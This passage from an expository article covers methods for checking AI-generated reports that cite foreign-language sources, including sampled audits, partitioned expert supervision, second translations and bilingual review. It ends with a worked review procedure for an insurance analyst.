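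The Pali study sampled in a similar way. Of the 500 translations that its first risk ranking placed highest, 28 percent had major errors according to the model panel's labels, compared with 6.9 percent of the whole sample. The weighted estimate for the full collection was 2.9 percent. Major errors also appeared in 1.8 percent of the sampled translations from the lowest-risk fifth, and an auditor who checked only passages ranked as high-risk would have missed them.

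Researchers also use small audits to decide whether to trust an automatic judge. For *Multilingual Reasoning Cascades Need More Context* (2026), two people independently labelled about 0.25 percent of the translations. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.72 between the two people, and 0.68 and 0.77 between each of them and the judge. Because these scores were similar, the researchers used the judge to label all the translations. That is reasonable for counting kinds of error across a dataset, but it doesn't make the judge's verdict on a single sentence reliable.

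### Supervision divided among specialists

A report that draws on Russian, Chinese and Arabic sources may have no single reader who can check all of it. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposes a method for a similar problem, in which knowledge is divided among experts. A cardiologist may not know what illness a patient has but may be certain that it isn't heart disease. The method uses such judgments to estimate how often an AI system is right.

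Each question has K possible answers, and each answer belongs to one expert's field. The researcher picks an expert at random and asks only whether the correct answer lies in that field. If the expert says yes, the researcher has the correct answer. If the expert says no, that option is ruled out, and the researcher notes whether the system had chosen it. Let q be the share of these cases in which the system had avoided the ruled-out option. Then

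estimated accuracy = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

The formula works because a randomly chosen "no" exposes a wrong answer once in K − 1 times, so each exposed error stands for K − 1 errors. With four options and q = 0.95, the system chose a ruled-out option 5 percent of the time. Its estimated error rate is three times that, or 15 percent, and the formula gives the matching accuracy of 3 × 0.95 − 2, or 85 percent.

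A ruling contains less information than a full answer, so the researcher needs more rulings. Matching the precision of one full answer takes 1 + (K − 2)/A rulings, where K is the number of options and A is the system's accuracy. That is about 3.4 rulings in the example, but 71 when there are 16 options and the system is right 20 percent of the time.

On medical exam questions, the accuracy of GPT-5 nano estimated from 300 rulings was 92.7 percent, the same as the accuracy calculated from the full answer key. The standard error was 2.7 points, compared with 1.5 for 300 full answers. On Japanese financial reports from 16 industries, the estimates were much less stable. Combining rulings with some full answers usually gave steadier estimates. Yin and colleagues also used the estimates to guide an automatic search for better agent designs, and the resulting agents beat hand-designed ones on three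 benchmarks. However, the researchers generated the rulings from known answers instead of asking cardiologists or financial analysts, so the experiments don't include experts who are unsure or mistaken.

The formula is hard to apply to languages because a question such as whether the terminal has reopened isn't tied to one language in the way a diagnosis is tied to one medical field. A Russian speaker can establish that the Russian story doesn't support a claim, but a Chinese story still might. Readers also wouldn't rule out options at random. If they mostly rule out absurd options that no system would choose, q is close to 1 and the estimated accuracy is close to 100 percent, whatever the real accuracy is.

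The division of work is more useful here than the mathematics. Each reader can answer a narrow question about a passage in their own language, as the RAGTIME assessors did, and one well-founded objection is enough to reject a sentence. The absence of objections proves less, because some errors show only when the passages are compared. If the Russian story is about one terminal and the Arabic story about another, each reader may approve their own citation even though the English sentence wrongly combines the two.

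### Cost, speed and coverage

The estimates of cost in this table are rough, and they assume a report of about eight sentences.

| Proposal | Cost and speed | Coverage | Tests on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence record | Seconds to produce, a few minutes to read | Every claim | Parts of it, mostly with readable sources |
| Word-by-word aids | Up to an hour of the overseer's time | Selected sentences | Eight people, old translations |
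| Abstention | Almost free, but more questions go unanswered | Every claim | None in MTRACE |
| Second translation | Seconds to produce, a few minutes to compare | Every cited passage | Intelligence analysts reading Persian |
| Claim and opposite | Seconds | Every claim | None, only models |
| Bilingual audit | One to five hours for 59 checks | A sample from many reports | Common research practice, but untested as an aid to overseers |
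| Divided supervision | One reader per language | Passages sent to readers | Simulated experts only |

The question-answer tables that Ki and colleagues tested could also be part of an evidence record, but participants used them for translation out of their own language. The machine checks cover everything cheaply but can make the same mistakes as the system. A bilingual reader is far more independent but can read only a little, so it makes sense to use the machine checks to select what the reader sees.

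### A review procedure for the analyst's report

The following procedure combines these proposals. Its parts have the support described above, but nobody seems to have tested the whole procedure, and the order of the steps is based only on reasoning.

Before she opens the report, the analyst writes down the questions her decision depends on: whether the terminal is loading, who has confirmed it, and whether ships are waiting. Suppose three of the report's eight sentences answer these questions. Writing the questions first keeps her from giving the most attention to whichever sentences read oddly.

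The system then supplies an evidence record for every sentence. A program checks that each quoted passage occurs in the stored story, and the system marks any sentence without a passage as unsupported, including those that state facts drawn from the model's training, such as the terminal's yearly capacity. Asking for the figure in Russian as well may show that the model's answer is uncertain, but she still needs a document before she can rely on it.

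Next, a translation system from another developer translates each passage along with the sentences around it. It must work without the English claim or the first translation, which it might otherwise repeat. If it keeps the "not", the analyst sees that the ministry did not confirm the resumption, and she stops relying on that sentence. If it also drops the "not", nothing looks wrong, so the procedure needs another step.

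A bilingual reader therefore checks all three deciding sentences, even if the machines agree about them. The reader also checks any other sentence on which the translations differ and one chosen at random from the rest. That makes four or five passages, or at most about 25 minutes of reading, possibly split among speakers of two or three languages. For each passage, the reader first answers an open question, such as "What did the ministry say about loading?", and sees the claim only afterwards, so that the claim doesn't influence the answer. The reader then compares both translations with the original. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025), raters who saw two translations side by side marked more major accuracy errors in Chinese-to-English translations than raters who saw one at a time.

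The Russian speaker reads *не*, and the analyst corrects the sentence. She then has the system search in Russian for the opposite of the report's original claim, for example "ministry denies terminal has reopened", and for any later statement. This gives her some chance of finding the next day's correction, which none of the earlier steps could reveal. If two sentences rely on stories in different languages, she also checks the translations to confirm that both stories name the same terminal and date.

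Each sentence in the final report is labelled as confirmed by someone who reads the source language, compared by machine only, or unsupported. If no Russian speaker is available that day, the sentence about the ministry keeps the machine-only label, and the overseer treats the state of the terminal as unknown or puts off insuring the cargo.

Once a month, an auditor at the insurance company draws 59 citations from all the analysts' reports, favoring those that supported large decisions. Bilingual readers check them, and the auditor records which errors had already passed the second translation. If most of them did, the two translation systems tend to fail on the same passages, and the company should replace one of them or send more passages to bilingual readers.
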